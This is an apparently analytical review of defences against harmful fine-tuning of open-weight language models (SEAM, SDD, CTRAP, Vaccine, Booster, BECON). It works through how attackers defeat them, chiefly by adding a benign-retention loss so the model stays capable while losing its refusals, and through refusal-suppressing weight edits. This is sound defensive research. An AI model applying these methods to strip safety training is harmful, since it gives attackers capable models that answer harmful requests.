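When the cosine is negative, the last term adds to L_c, so the step that makes the model more harmful also makes it less capable. For example, if g_h has length 2, g_c has length 1, the cosine is −0.5 and η is 0.01, the harmful loss falls by 0.04 and the capability loss rises by 0.01. The damage depends on the gradients' lengths as well as the angle between them, but SEAM's cosine term controls only the angle. The calculation holds only near the released weights, because both gradients change as the attacker updates the weights.

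Minimising the cosine exactly requires second derivatives of both losses, which take far too much computation for a large model. Wang and colleagues instead compute each gradient twice, at θ and at slightly shifted weights, and estimate the second-derivative terms from the difference. They prove a bound on the estimate's error that shrinks as the shift gets smaller.

The full objective has two more terms. One raises the loss on harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more steps and damages the model more in the process. The other trains the model to refuse harmful requests. No term trains directly on benign answers. Wang and colleagues found that the refusal term preserved general ability better. Without it, the model's general performance was close to chance. When they removed the cosine term instead, attacks barely affected capability, which is good evidence that the opposed gradients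 cause the collapse.

In the main test, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 1,000 harmful BeaverTails examples for 250 steps, at five strengths. The harm score is the average output of a classifier trained on BeaverTails, as a percentage. Capability is the average score on four knowledge and reasoning tests, including MMLU.

| Attack strength | Harm, undefended | Harm, SEAM | Capability, undefended | Capability, SEAM |
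|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0 | 5.0 | 51.6 | 50.8 |
| 1 (weakest) | 47.3 | 2.6 | 51.7 | 47.9 |
| 2 | 77.5 | 3.1 | 50.6 | 42.7 |
| 3 | 80.4 | 5.5 | 49.7 | 39.3 |
| 4 | 78.8 | 0.2 | 49.8 | 25.8 |
| 5 (strongest) | 79.5 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 26.6 |

The SEAM model collapsed under attacks at strengths 4 and 5. Its capability score was close to chance, and its sample answers were strings of short words and punctuation. At strengths 1 and 2, it mostly resisted the attack. It lost some ability but still scored well above chance, and its sample answers at strength 2 were ordinary refusals. SEAM therefore combines self-destruction with much of the resistance that anchoring defences aim for, and this resistance explains the low harm scores under weaker attacks.

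Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harm score exceeds 10% while its capability score exceeds 30%. None of their harmful-only attacks compromised Llama-2 when they used the same kinds of harm as the defence training. When they trained SEAM on seven categories of harm and attacked it with the others, the weakest attack narrowly compromised the model, with a harm score of 11.7% and a capability score of 49.7%. One attack also compromised a defended 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model (17.5% and 40.4%), and one compromised an 8-billion-parameter version (12.6% and 35.5%). The undefended Llama 3 models had harm scores of 77% to 78% under the same attacks, so SEAM still prevented most of the harm. SEAM also lowered the larger model's capability score from 61.5% to 55.2% before any attack.

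SEAM's trap is designed to respond to gradient descent on harmful data, so an attacker can avoid it by changing the weights in some other way. Wang and colleagues found that an edit that suppresses refusals without fine-tuning succeeded 98% of the time against SEAM, compared with 99% against the undefended model. Kuo and colleagues independently found SEAM vulnerable to the same kind of edit.

### Giving harmful requests unrelated answers

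SDD (Self-Degraded Defence) is the simplest of the three self-destruction defences, since it changes only the training data. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SDD*, paired harmful instructions with well-written answers to unrelated, harmless questions. They drew these answers at random from public datasets and replaced any that a text-similarity model rated too close to the request. They then fine-tuned the model on the pairs in the ordinary way. Someone who asks the finished model for help with a crime might get instructions for making coffee. (A variant that first states a refusal gave comparable protection.)

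The reasoning starts from what malicious fine-tuning does to the model's original answers. Let x be a harmful request, y_c the answer the attacker wants and y_o the answer the model gave before. Chen and colleagues describe the attacker as maximising

1 / (1 + exp[r(x, y_o) − r(x, y_c)])

where r scores an answer. The fraction grows as the harmful answer gains on the original one. In an ordinary model the original answer is a refusal, so the attack suppresses refusals. In an SDD model it is a piece of good general writing, so the attack should suppress good general writing and damage the ability to follow instructions.

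This argument has a gap, because the attack makes good answers to harmful requests less likely but doesn't have to affect good answers to harmless ones. The damage may well spread, since the same weights produce both kinds of answer. Chen and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model, harmful fine-tuning can lower general accuracy under some conditions. They don't prove that SDD creates those conditions, so the argument rests on the experiments.

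Chen and colleagues attacked two Llama-2 models with 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples and rated the answers from 1 to 5 using Qi and colleagues' benchmark. For the undefended Llama2-7b-chat, the share of answers with the top harm rating rose from 0.3% to 80.0% after 100 examples. With SDD, it was 0% before the attacks and after each of them. They point out that this doesn't mean every answer was harmless, and the average rating after 50 examples was 2.57. SDD did less well on Llama2-7b, the version without chat training. The share with the top rating was 15.1% before the attack and 18.1% after 100 examples, compared with 26.7% and 43.3% without the defence.

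Malicious fine-tuning sharply reduced the SDD chat model's capability, as intended. Its MMLU score dropped from 47.0% to 29.3%, and its score on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, from 33.0% to 13.8%. Fine-tuning on harmless conversations instead raised the two scores to 49.1% and 35.0%. Chen and colleagues do not report how the undefended model scored on these tests after the same attack, so they don't show directly that SDD caused the drop. It probably caused most of it, because Yang and colleagues' undefended models lost little ability in similar attacks.

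### What happens when the attacker protects capability?

All three defences assume that the attacker minimises L_h and does nothing about L_c. Adding a benign-retention term breaks that assumption and might prevent the collapse.

Chen and colleagues allow their attacker "any data or any loss function", but they tested SDD only against fine-tuning on harmful data alone and on benign data alone. They did not try mixing the two or adding a benign-retention term to the loss.

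Yi and colleagues did mix harmful and benign data, as a customer hiding an attack from a fine-tuning service would. When 25% of the examples were harmful and the rest were sentiment classification, CTRAP's harm scores were between 0.9% and 5.0% on the three models, compared with 21.8% to 30.2% without a defence. These are strong results for a service, but weaker evidence about an attacker who wants to keep general ability, because classifying sentiment uses very little of it. The paper also gives no capability scores for these runs, so a low harm score could come from a working model that refuses or from a broken one.

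Of these defences, SEAM has had the most thorough testing by its developers. Wang and colleagues mixed harmful examples with Alpaca's general instructions and measured both harm and capability. With 20% harmful data, the SEAM model had a harm score of 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. Its capability score was 50.8%, almost exactly what it had been before the attack. Wang and colleagues describe a "graceful utility degradation" as the harmful share grows, but the capability scores hardly fell. The model did not self-destruct in this test, and its harm score stayed low because it resisted learning harmful answers.

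They also tested an attacker who knows about the trap and trains to realign the two gradients, but the model still collapsed under the three strongest attacks, with a harm score of zero. They couldn't repair a collapsed model afterwards either. Training it on 10,000 benign examples, with 50 times the computation of the original attack, raised its capability score only from 24.5% to 25.5%. An attacker who wants to keep the model useful would probably have to prevent the collapse during the attack.

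In the most relevant test, Wang and colleagues attacked the SEAM model with a mixed objective, L_h + λL_c. As λ rose from 0 to 0.20, the largest value they tried, the model's harm score rose from 3.1% to 9.4% and its capability score from 42.7% to 44.6%. They conclude that SEAM is robust to such attacks, and 9.4% is low compared with the undefended model's harm score of 65.7%. But both scores moved in the attacker's favour, and the harm score ended just below the 10% threshold. The harm scores are also nearly identical to those from the mixed-data test (5.5%, 5.5%, 9.1% and 9.4% in this test, and 5.5%, 5.5%, 9.1% and 9.5% in that one). This could be a coincidence or a copying error, but it is a reason to want the experiment repeated.

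A larger problem is that they ran this test only at strength 2, where the SEAM model keeps most of its ability even without a retention term. The test therefore doesn't show whether the term would prevent the collapse seen at strengths 4 and 5. Wang and colleagues leave attacks that pursue a harmful task "while preserving model capabilities" to future research.

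## What does a benign-retention term change in the attack?

A harmful-only attacker has to test the model to find out whether it is still useful. They can save copies during training and keep the best one, but nothing in the training pushes the weights towards a useful model. A benign-retention term builds the second success condition, L_c ≤ τ_c, into the training, so it affects every step instead of only being checked afterwards.

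Zloczower and colleagues proposed this attack in May 2026, in the first version of *One Step to the Side*. They argued that it should defeat both anchoring and self-destruction defences. The argument is strong for self-destruction but much weaker for anchoring.

### How the term changes each step

With g_h and g_c again standing for the gradients of the harmful and capability losses, the gradient of the mixed objective is

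∇(L_h + λL_c) = g_h + λg_c

A step of size η moves the weights from θ to θ − η(g_h + λg_c). To first order, the two losses change by

change in L_h ≈ −η(‖g_h‖² + λ g_h · g_c)

change in L_c ≈ −η(λ‖g_c‖² + g_h · g_c)

A self-destruction defence tries to make g_h · g_c negative, so that each gradient undoes some of the other's work. The weight λ then decides which loss gives way. If the cosine of the angle between the gradients is −c, with c between 0 and 1, a small step lowers both losses whenever

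c‖g_h‖ / ‖g_c‖ < λ < ‖g_h‖ / (c‖g_c‖)

In the SEAM example above, g_h has length 2, g_c has length 1 and the cosine is −0.5. A harmful-only step of size 0.01 lowered the harmful loss by 0.04 but raised the capability loss by 0.01. Adding the benign-retention term with any weight λ between 1 and 4 lowers both losses. With λ = 2, a step of the same size lowers the harmful loss by 0.02, half as much as before, and lowers the capability loss by 0.01.

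The range narrows as c grows and closes only at c = 1, when the gradients are exactly opposite. If a defence makes the cosine negative but not −1, some λ therefore still works, at least for one small step. The range also shifts as the weights change, so a fixed λ may fall outside it for part of a run.

λ sets the trade-off between the two losses. With λ = 2, the attacker accepts a rise of up to 2 in the harmful loss for each fall of 1 in the capability loss. Setting λ to 0 gives the harmful-only attack, and a very large λ gives something close to ordinary benign fine-tuning. Training settles where g_h = −λg_c. Either both gradients are zero there, or they point in exactly opposite directions and no small change can improve both losses.

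### A trap with a way out

Consider a model with just two weights, u and v, released at (0, 0), with losses

L_h = (1 − u)²

L_c = (u − v)²

The model is harmful when u = 1 and useful when u and v are equal. At release the harmful loss is 1 and the capability loss is 0, as a developer would want.

The harmful loss doesn't depend on v, so a harmful-only attack changes only u. It ends at (1, 0), where the harmful loss is 0 and the capability loss is 1. Every step that lowers the harmful loss also raises the capability loss, which is what a self-destruction defence is designed to achieve.

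With the benign-retention term added at λ = 1, the attacker minimises (1 − u)² + (u − v)², which is zero only at (1, 1). The sum is bowl-shaped, so gradient descent with small enough steps reaches that point, where the model is fully harmful and fully useful.

The trap looks formidable from inside. At (0.2, 0), the gradients are

g_h = (−1.6, 0)

g_c = (0.4, −0.4)

and their cosine is −0.64 / (1.6 × 0.57), or about −0.71. Yet raising v lowers the capability loss without affecting the harmful loss at all. A harmful-only attacker never tries this because g_h has no component along v.

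In this example, the attack ends at the same point for every positive λ, but a larger λ lowers the peak capability loss along the way. If the steps are very small, the capability loss peaks at about 0.52 with λ = 0.1, 0.08 with λ = 1 and 0.002 with λ = 10. With λ = 1, the step from (0.2, 0) still raises the capability loss, but half as fast as a harmful-only step would. The retention term also slows the attack. With λ = 1, the harmful loss takes a little over twice as long to fall to 0.01 as it does without the term.

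Training for harm first and repairing the model afterwards does not give the same result as including the retention term from the start. Benign training alone from (1, 0) lowers u and raises v by equal amounts, stopping at (0.5, 0.5). The model is useful again, but its harmful loss is back up to 0.25. Real models may be harder to repair than the toy, since Wang and colleagues could not repair a collapsed SEAM model even with 10,000 benign examples. An attacker therefore has good reason to keep the damage small throughout, which favours a larger λ than the toy's final result suggests.

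The actual defences have fairly clear counterparts to v. SDD relies on damage spreading from answers to harmful requests to answers to harmless ones, and the retention term trains directly on the latter. In CTRAP, a harmful step makes the word "error" likely in ordinary dialogue, and training on ordinary dialogue makes it unlikely again. A model with billions of weights has many directions in which training can undo the damage. But the toy model has only one valley, and gradient descent on a real model's losses is not guaranteed to undo the damage as cleanly.

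### A conflict with no way out

Change the capability loss so that the same weight has to do two incompatible jobs:

L_h = (1 − u)²

L_c = u²

The model is harmful at u = 1 and useful at u = 0. Setting the derivative of L_h + λL_c to zero gives u = 1/(1 + λ), so each λ gives a different compromise between harmfulness and usefulness.

| λ | Best u | Harmful loss | Capability loss |
|---|---|---|---|
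| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

No λ makes both losses zero. For any u between 0 and 1, the square roots of the two losses sum to exactly 1, so an attack can succeed only if the thresholds τ_h and τ_c satisfy √τ_h + √τ_c ≥ 1. If the tester sets both thresholds at 0.1, the sum is about 0.63 and every attack fails, whatever its objective or budget.

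A harmful-only test gives the same results for both toy models. It keeps v at 0 in the first one, where (u − v)² equals u², so the tester would see identical losses at every step and the same collapse at the end, even though one model is safe by this standard and the other is vulnerable. This is the best reason to add the retention term when a harmful-only attack has made a model collapse.

To count a collapse as protection, a developer would have to show, much as in the second toy example, that no weights within the attacker's reach satisfy both L_h ≤ τ_h and L_c ≤ τ_c. This can hardly be true of all possible weights, since they include those of the fine-tuned undefended reference model. The developer therefore has to state the attack budget for which the claim holds.

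A tester who tries many values of λ without success has not shown that harm and usefulness conflict. Suppose an attacker could reach only three models, with harmful and capability losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6), and success required both losses to be at most 0.6. Only the third model succeeds, but for every λ, one of the other two has a lower weighted sum. Training can also stall before it reaches a minimum.

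### Why the argument is weaker against anchoring defences

Many anchoring defences are designed to make the harmful gradient g_h small around the released weights, so that the harmful loss is nearly flat there. When g_h is close to zero, both terms in the formula for the change in L_h nearly vanish, including the one that contains λ. The retention term therefore cannot lower the harmful loss directly. It can only move the weights to a region where the harmful gradient may be larger.

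This works only if the benign gradient is large enough to move the weights and points towards the edge of a plateau in the harmful loss. Developers have already trained the released model on benign data, so g_c may be small too. In the first toy it is exactly zero at release, so the retention term does nothing until harmful training has moved u. Even a large benign gradient points towards better answers on benign tasks, and there is no general reason why that direction should lead to the plateau's edge. For example, fine-tuning on economics texts barely weakened TAR.

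A recent plateau defence gives both sides some evidence. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, introduced BECON, which penalises the progress of one simulated harmful step, much as Booster does, and also distorts the curvature of the harmful loss. They use the condition number κ, the ratio of the loss's steepest curvature to its shallowest. A large κ tends to slow gradient descent, because a step short enough for the steep directions makes little headway in the shallow ones. For an attacker taking very small steps, they prove a bound of the form

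L_h(θ_{t+1}) − L_h* ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^{t+1} [L_h(θ₀) − L_h*] − C Σᵢ (1 − 1/κ)^{t−i} ‖g_h(θᵢ)‖²

where θ₀ is the released weights, L_h* is the lowest possible harmful loss, C is a positive constant that depends on the step size, and the sum runs over steps 1 to t. The first part stays large when κ is large. The second part takes away from the guarantee whenever the attacker meets a sizeable harmful gradient.

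The bound requires small gradients at every point the attack visits, but BECON's training flattens the loss only within one short step of the released weights. The bound also assumes that the harmful loss is bowl-shaped everywhere and that the attacker follows the exact harmful gradient on the full dataset. An attack with a mixed objective follows a different path, which the bound does not cover. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. In harmful-only attacks on Llama-2-7B, BECON's harm score, measured with the BeaverTails moderation model, was 1.0% after five passes through the data and 50.2% after fifty.

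The mixed-data experiments with BECON are some evidence against the idea that benign gradients lead off a plateau. The fine-tuning data contained 250 harmful examples and 750 school mathematics problems. The same judge gave a harm score of 7.1% with BECON and 27.9% with ordinary safety training. The BECON model also answered more of the mathematics correctly (15.6% against 10.5%), so the benign gradients had clearly moved its weights, but not to a very harmful state. However, this was a test of a fine-tuning service, with few harmful examples and a narrow benign task. An attacker who holds the weights could use far more of both kinds of data.

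### The proponents' reply

Proponents of the mixed objective can answer that the released weights are, at best, a minimum of the loss on the developer's own benign data. The attacker picks different benign data, for which the gradient is unlikely to be zero. A defence that removed every benign gradient would also stop honest users from adapting the model, which is a main reason for releasing weights.

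Defenders usually treat this adaptability as a requirement. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) lists "trainability" as a condition for a successful defence: users should be able to improve the model on a harmless dataset in about as many steps as without the defence. BECON roughly meets this condition. After benign fine-tuning, its accuracy was 93.5% on sentiment classification and 88.5% on news classification, compared with 93.9% and 84.1% for the undefended model, although it did slightly worse on mathematics. So benign gradients are available to an attacker. Whether they help reduce the harmful loss depends on how much the benign and harmful tasks have in common.

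A small example makes this concrete. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, describe a model with weights a and b that multiplies its input, either 1 or −1, by ab. Let the harmful task be to return the input unchanged, so that

L_h = ½(ab − 1)²

At (0, 0) both parts of the gradient are zero, so plain gradient descent on harmful data alone never changes the weights. Whether adding a retention term helps the attacker depends on the benign task. If the benign loss is ½(b − 1)², the retention term pushes b above zero. This makes the harmful gradient along a nonzero, and training proceeds to (1, 1), where both losses are zero. If the benign task depends only on a third weight, the retention term changes only that weight, and a and b stay at zero.

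The proponents' reply is right about the first case, but it doesn't show how to tell which case applies to a real model. The benign data may also be unnecessary, because almost any random nudge to a and b would let the attacker escape (0, 0), and ordinary training contains plenty of randomness. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, add that flattening the loss is unlikely to protect a model, because a flatter loss lets an attacker take larger steps without making training unstable. So if a mixed attack defeats an anchoring defence, the retention term may have contributed little.

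Work on linear models gives another reason to expect some overlap between harmful and benign training. In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) studied the case where the attacker trains only a final layer on top of fixed features. They found that a developer's ability to choose features that make harmful training slow and benign training fast depends on the directions in which the two datasets vary most.

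Suppose the data vary in two directions, and the curvature of the loss in each direction is the variation multiplied by a scaling the developer chooses. If harmful data vary by 4 and 1 and benign data by 1 and 4, scalings of 4 and 1 give harmful curvatures of 16 and 1 and benign curvatures of 4 and 4. The harmful condition number is then 16 and the benign one is 1, which is what the developer wants. But if both datasets vary by 4 and 1, their condition numbers are equal whatever scalings the developer chooses. Zheng and colleagues show more generally that when the main directions of the two datasets line up perfectly, no choice of features can make one task as hard as possible and the other as easy as possible.

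Harmful and harmless answers in a chat model have much in common, so the overlap is probably considerable. An attacker can also choose benign data that resembles the harmful data. Both points suggest that a defence can't easily keep harmful training hard while keeping benign training easy. But they don't show that benign gradients move the model off a plateau, and the theory covers only linear models.

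### What is proved and what is conjectured

The underlying argument against both kinds of defence is that the attacker can leave the region that the developer's training covered. One counterexample is enough to prove that local protection does not imply global protection. For example, a harmful loss could be flat up to a distance ρ from the released weights and fall to zero at 2ρ, and no test within ρ would detect the fall. The first two-weight toy example is a counterexample for self-destruction, because harm and capability conflict along the path that harmful-only training takes but not at (1, 1).

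The argument doesn't depend on the benign-retention term. Zloczower and colleagues also described, in the first version of their paper, an attack that keeps the harmful-only objective and changes only the training path, so that the weights leave the protected neighbourhood early. This may be the more natural way to exploit locality in an anchoring defence.

A stronger result covers defences that slow training by inflating how strongly a model's weight matrices stretch their inputs, while leaving the model's answers unchanged. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove that an attacker who understands such a defence can undo the inflation by enlarging the network, and that the overhead grows linearly with model size. In their test on a model with 360 million parameters, undoing the defence took about four times as many parameters at the weakest setting and ten times at the strongest. This overhead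 is real but modest for a well-funded attacker. The theorem does not apply to defences that work by means other than slowing convergence, such as a trap that ruins the model.

*One Step to the Side* conjectures that any capability a defence has locked inside a model can be unlocked again. This covers only abilities still present in the weights, not ones the model never learned. Nobody has proved the conjecture. A proof would have to show that some weights make the model both harmful and useful, that some practical form of training can reach them from the released model, and that this takes fewer resources than the attacker's alternatives. The similarity between defended and undefended models makes the first claim plausible, but the other two remain open.

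Some theory offers limited support for the conjecture. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues cite work suggesting that high-loss points from which gradient descent cannot escape are rare in deep networks, and that finding one is computationally intractable even where they exist. A developer who wanted to release a model at such a point would therefore struggle to find one. However, the claim of rarity applies to typical networks, and a defence deliberately searches for unusual ones.

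The revised version of the paper, *A Few Steps Further*, makes the narrower claim that current defences mostly delay malicious fine-tuning. This claim is easier to test, and it allows that a defence could delay an attacker long enough to matter. To show that a defence does so, a developer would need to establish a limit on the progress an attacker can make along every path the threat model allows. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues argue that guaranteeing resistance requires such a limit, and that no measurement of how much harmful information the released model contains can replace it.

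## What happened when one mixed objective was tried on six defences?

SEAM's developers tested a mixed objective only on their own defence, and only at one attack strength. In May 2026, *One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested a single attack, SideStepper, on six defences that other teams had proposed. SideStepper minimises the harmful loss on a set of harmful examples plus the capability loss on general instructions from Alpaca. The Alpaca instructions serve only to keep the model useful; they teach no refusals, so they do nothing to make it safe again.

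### One attack, sixteen defended models

The team attacked four anchoring defences (Booster, Vaccine, VAA and Unlearn-Smooth, which is the sharpness-aware unlearning method of Fan and colleagues) and two self-destruction defences (CTRAP and SDD). They followed the published recipes to train five of the six into three chat models, Llama-2-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For Unlearn-Smooth, they used a defended version of Zephyr-7B that the method's developers had released. They attacked each of the sixteen defended models three times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples.

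SideStepper used the same data, λ and training settings against every defence. An attacker who tuned these to a particular defence might do better, so the results may understate how well the attack can work.

The harm score in this study is a harmful-response rate: the share of answers that the HarmBench classifier, a model that gives a yes-or-no verdict, labels harmful. The questions were 18,189 harmful requests from BeaverTails that the attack had not trained on. With that many questions, the sampling error in a single run is well under one percentage point, so larger differences between seeds must come from the training. Capability is the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests:

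- MMLU, the broad test of academic knowledge
- TruthfulQA, questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions
- HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short passage
- ARC-Easy, school science questions

Averaged over the three seeds, SideStepper raised the harmful-response rate of all six defended models, by between 0.200 and 0.738 on a scale from 0 to 1. Average capability changed by between −0.018 and +0.065, except for Unlearn-Smooth, where it rose by 0.263. Whatever the explanation turns out to be, the attack made the models more harmful with almost no loss of measured capability.

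How harmful the models became is less clear, because Zloczower and colleagues report only how much the attack changed each defended model's rate of harmful answers. A model whose rate rose by 0.738 must have ended at 0.738 or higher, so it was answering most harmful requests. A model whose rate rose by 0.200 could have ended at 0.200, still giving harmless answers to four requests in five. CTRAP's rises, 0.229 to 0.375, were at most about half the largest one, and some of its protection may have survived, but we can't tell because the team did not run SideStepper on an undefended model for comparison.

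### The same defences under their original attacks

The team also ran each defence's original attack, meaning the kind its developers had used, with their own harmful data and the same tests. They argue that if a defence holds against its original attack but falls to SideStepper, the cause must be the new attack and not a mistake in rebuilding the defence. The table shows how much the original attacks raised each model's harmful-response rate, and the range of the change in average capability across the three models.

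| Defence | Data in the original attack | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Capability change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRAP | 10% harmful | 0.029 | 0.020 | 0.075 | +0.007 to +0.024 |
| Booster | 10% harmful | 0.157 | 0.102 | 0.340 | −0.008 to +0.005 |
| Vaccine | 10% harmful | −0.002 | 0.025 | 0.636 | −0.012 to +0.020 |
| VAA | 10% harmful | 0.565 | 0.439 | 0.684 | −0.090 to +0.050 |
| SDD | all harmful | 0.570 | 0.689 | 0.785 | −0.019 to +0.003 |

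Some cases fit the argument well. On Llama-2, the original attack barely changed Vaccine's harmful-response rate (−0.002), while SideStepper raised it by 0.701. CTRAP resisted its original attack on all three models, with rises of 0.020 to 0.075, but was less effective against SideStepper on all three.

But the argument applies only to defences that withstood their original attacks, and nine of the sixteen models did not. The original attacks raised their harmful-response rates by at least 0.340. The nine are all three SDD models, all three VAA models, Unlearn-Smooth, and the Llama-3.1 versions of Booster and Vaccine. For these models, SideStepper's success adds little to what a simpler attack had already achieved.

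SideStepper did not always do better than the attack it was meant to improve on. Its largest rise on any model was 0.738, less than the original attack's 0.785 on the SDD version of Llama-3.1. It also did worse on the VAA version of Qwen3, where it raised the rate by 0.239 on average, compared with 0.439 for the original attack. The standard deviation over SideStepper's three runs on that model was 0.285, larger than the average rise, which puts the standard error at about 0.16. The gap of 0.200 between the attacks is not much more than that, so the result is equally poor evidence that VAA resists SideStepper and that SideStepper beats VAA on this model. An attacker can run the attack several times and keep the best result, so the average understates the danger when runs vary this much.

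Some of the early failures may come from how the team built the defences. They generally kept each defence's settings the same across the three models, although the defence's developers had mostly chosen those settings on older Llama models. Booster, at least, is sensitive to its settings. When Huang and colleagues raised the weight of Booster's penalty from 20 to 100, its harm score rose from 5.2% to 77.2%. A developer defending Llama-3.1 would presumably tune the defence to that model, and might make it sturdier than the versions tested here.

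The models also had different system prompts. Llama-2 had its standard safety prompt, while Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 had a neutral one. An attacker who has the weights would leave out the safety prompt, so Llama-2's results may overstate how well its defences work. The prompt could partly explain why Vaccine looked so strong on Llama-2 and so weak on Llama-3.1, but Vaccine also held up on Qwen3, which had no safety prompt.

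### What changed besides the benign-retention term

Adding a benign-retention term does not explain the jump from −0.002 to 0.701, because the original attack on Vaccine already minimised both losses, with nine benign examples in every ten. The same was true of the original attacks on Booster, CTRAP and VAA. SideStepper gave benign data a smaller share than these four attacks did.

The increase was in harmful examples. SideStepper trained on 10,000 of them. The reproduced attack on CTRAP used 500 examples in total, of which 50 were harmful, and the one on SDD used 100. Against CTRAP, SideStepper therefore used 200 times as many harmful examples as the attack it replaced. The original attacks made more passes through their data, but even counting repeats, SideStepper's model was trained on about 30 times as many.

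More data alone can easily produce a jump like Vaccine's. Huang and colleagues tested both Booster and Vaccine against larger uploads, keeping the harmful share fixed at 10%. The scores below are for Llama-2-7B and come from the BeaverTails moderation model.

| Examples uploaded | Of which harmful | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 13.6% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
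| 1,000 | 100 | 33.7% | 28.3% | 8.3% |
| 1,500 | 150 | 63.9% | 53.6% | 20.1% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 74.0% | 66.7% | 33.6% |
| 2,500 | 250 | 75.3% | 73.8% | 50.9% |

With larger uploads, Vaccine's harm score rose by 69 points while the benign share stayed the same, about as large a rise as between the original attack and SideStepper. At 2,500 examples, Vaccine offered almost no more protection than ordinary safety training. Larger uploads also meant more training steps, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more examples from that of longer training, but the benign-retention term did not change. Huang and colleagues found a smaller increase in the Vaccine study, where only 5% of the data was harmful. Going from 500 to 2,500 examples raised Vaccine's score from 41.4% to 55.4%.

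CTRAP may be only partly responsible for its good results under its original attack, where the rises were 0.020 to 0.075. In the first row of the table, even a model with ordinary safety training scored only 13.6% with 50 harmful examples among 500. An attack that weak would probably have done little to an undefended Qwen3 or Llama-3.1 either.

The benign-retention explanation could still hold if the kind of benign data matters more than its share. Sorting sentences into positive and negative, the usual benign task in the original papers, uses little of a model's general ability, while following general instructions uses a lot of it. The Booster study gives this some support. Vaccine's harm score was 28.3% when the benign data came from sentiment classification and 43.4% when it came from AlpacaEval's general instructions, even though the second upload was smaller. But the AlpacaEval runs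 trained for considerably longer, and the model with ordinary safety training also got worse, going from 33.7% to 40.7%, so general instructions may loosen refusals in any model, defended or not.

Another measurement from the same study counts against the idea that benign steps help an attacker teach a model harmful answers. Huang and colleagues took a model that had been through ordinary safety training and fine-tuned it on harmful data alone and, separately, on sentiment data alone. The harmful loss fell sharply with the harmful data and rose slightly with the sentiment data. This would be expected if the two kinds of data have little in common, but it does not show how general instructions would affect a defended model.

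SideStepper also trained small added matrices, as in low-rank adaptation, whereas the original attacks on VAA, SDD and Unlearn-Smooth trained all of the model's weights. Booster's results from two different teams have already shown that a defence can look good in one of these settings and useless in the other. The original attack reduced the average accuracy of the VAA version of Llama-3.1 by 0.090, the largest loss in the reproduction, while no model lost more than 0.018 under SideStepper. The smaller losses could be due to the benign-retention term or to the added matrices, which leave the original weights unchanged and usually disturb a model less.

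### No collapse to prevent

The May experiments could not show whether the benign-retention term prevents collapse, because none of the attacks made a model with either self-destruction defence collapse.

SDD is the clearest case because its original test attack used no benign data. Chen and colleagues concluded that malicious fine-tuning causes "a marked decline in general capability" in models defended with SDD. In their test, fine-tuning a defended Llama-2 chat model on 100 harmful examples lowered its MMLU score by almost 18 points. When Zloczower and colleagues fine-tuned their own SDD-defended model on 100 harmful examples, its MMLU score fell by 0.7 points and its average capability by 0.3 points, while its harmful-response rate rose by 57 percentage points. The result was similar on the other two models. Fine-tuning on harmful examples alone already produced a harmful and capable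 model, so there was no collapse for SideStepper to prevent.

There are two likely explanations. SDD's trap may depend on details of the harmful data, in which case the defence is fragile and an attacker need only pick a different dataset. Or the rebuilt SDD models may never have had a working trap. The team used the data that SDD's developers released but did not reproduce the published collapse, so by their own standard they can't conclude from this test that SideStepper defeated SDD. A second attack in the same paper, which kept the harmful-only objective and changed only the training schedule, also defeated SDD.

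CTRAP did not collapse under its original attack either. Its average capability rose slightly on all three models, but the models had hardly become harmful, so there was little to trigger a trap that responds to harmful training. Under SideStepper, the harmful-response rate rose and capability stayed level, as the theory of the benign-retention term predicts for a self-destruction defence. This is the most encouraging result in the paper for that theory, but attributing it to the term would require training the same CTRAP models on the same 10,000 harmful examples without the benign ones and checking whether they collapsed.

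The capability tests might also have missed a collapse. They check which of the listed answers a model assigns the highest probability, and a model that repeats the word "error" when generating text could still rank those answers correctly. However, the classifier is unlikely to count a string of "error" as a harmful answer, so the harm scores imply that at least some of the attacked CTRAP models' answers were coherent.

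Under the original attacks, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell for all fifteen models in the main comparison, by as much as 0.124, while accuracy on ARC-Easy rose for fourteen of them. An average change near zero can therefore mean that a model lost accuracy on one test and gained about as much on another. The gains on ARC-Easy also hint that some of the defences had slightly reduced the models' ability, which further training then restored.

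### The odd case of Unlearn-Smooth

Unlearn-Smooth had by far the largest gain in capability, 0.263, but it is a poor example of a mixed objective protecting a model, because its original attack, with 20 examples and no benign data, raised average capability by 0.253. The gain on HellaSwag alone was 0.468, so the released model cannot have scored above 0.532 on that test before the attack. The released model was evidently impaired, and almost any further training seems to have repaired it.

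The harm score is a strange measure for this defence too, because Fan and colleagues trained the model to forget knowledge relevant to biological weapons, not to refuse the much wider range of requests in BeaverTails. The model's harmful-response rate rose by 0.675 under the original attack, but this may only mean that it went from answering badly to answering properly. Testing whether the forgotten knowledge returned would require measuring the model's accuracy on the biosecurity questions before and after SideStepper.

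### The one closer comparison

Zloczower and colleagues compared the harmful loss with and without the benign-retention term for one defended model, Vaccine on Qwen3-8B. The loss ended at 1.93 without the term and 1.74 with it. Because the loss is the average of −log p, these figures correspond to a typical probability of about 14.5% and 17.6% for each token of a harmful answer, so each token was about a fifth more likely with the term.

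The direction of the difference supports the team's theory for Vaccine, which is an anchoring defence, the type for which the theory most needs support. The benign gradients may have moved the weights to a region where harmful training works better.

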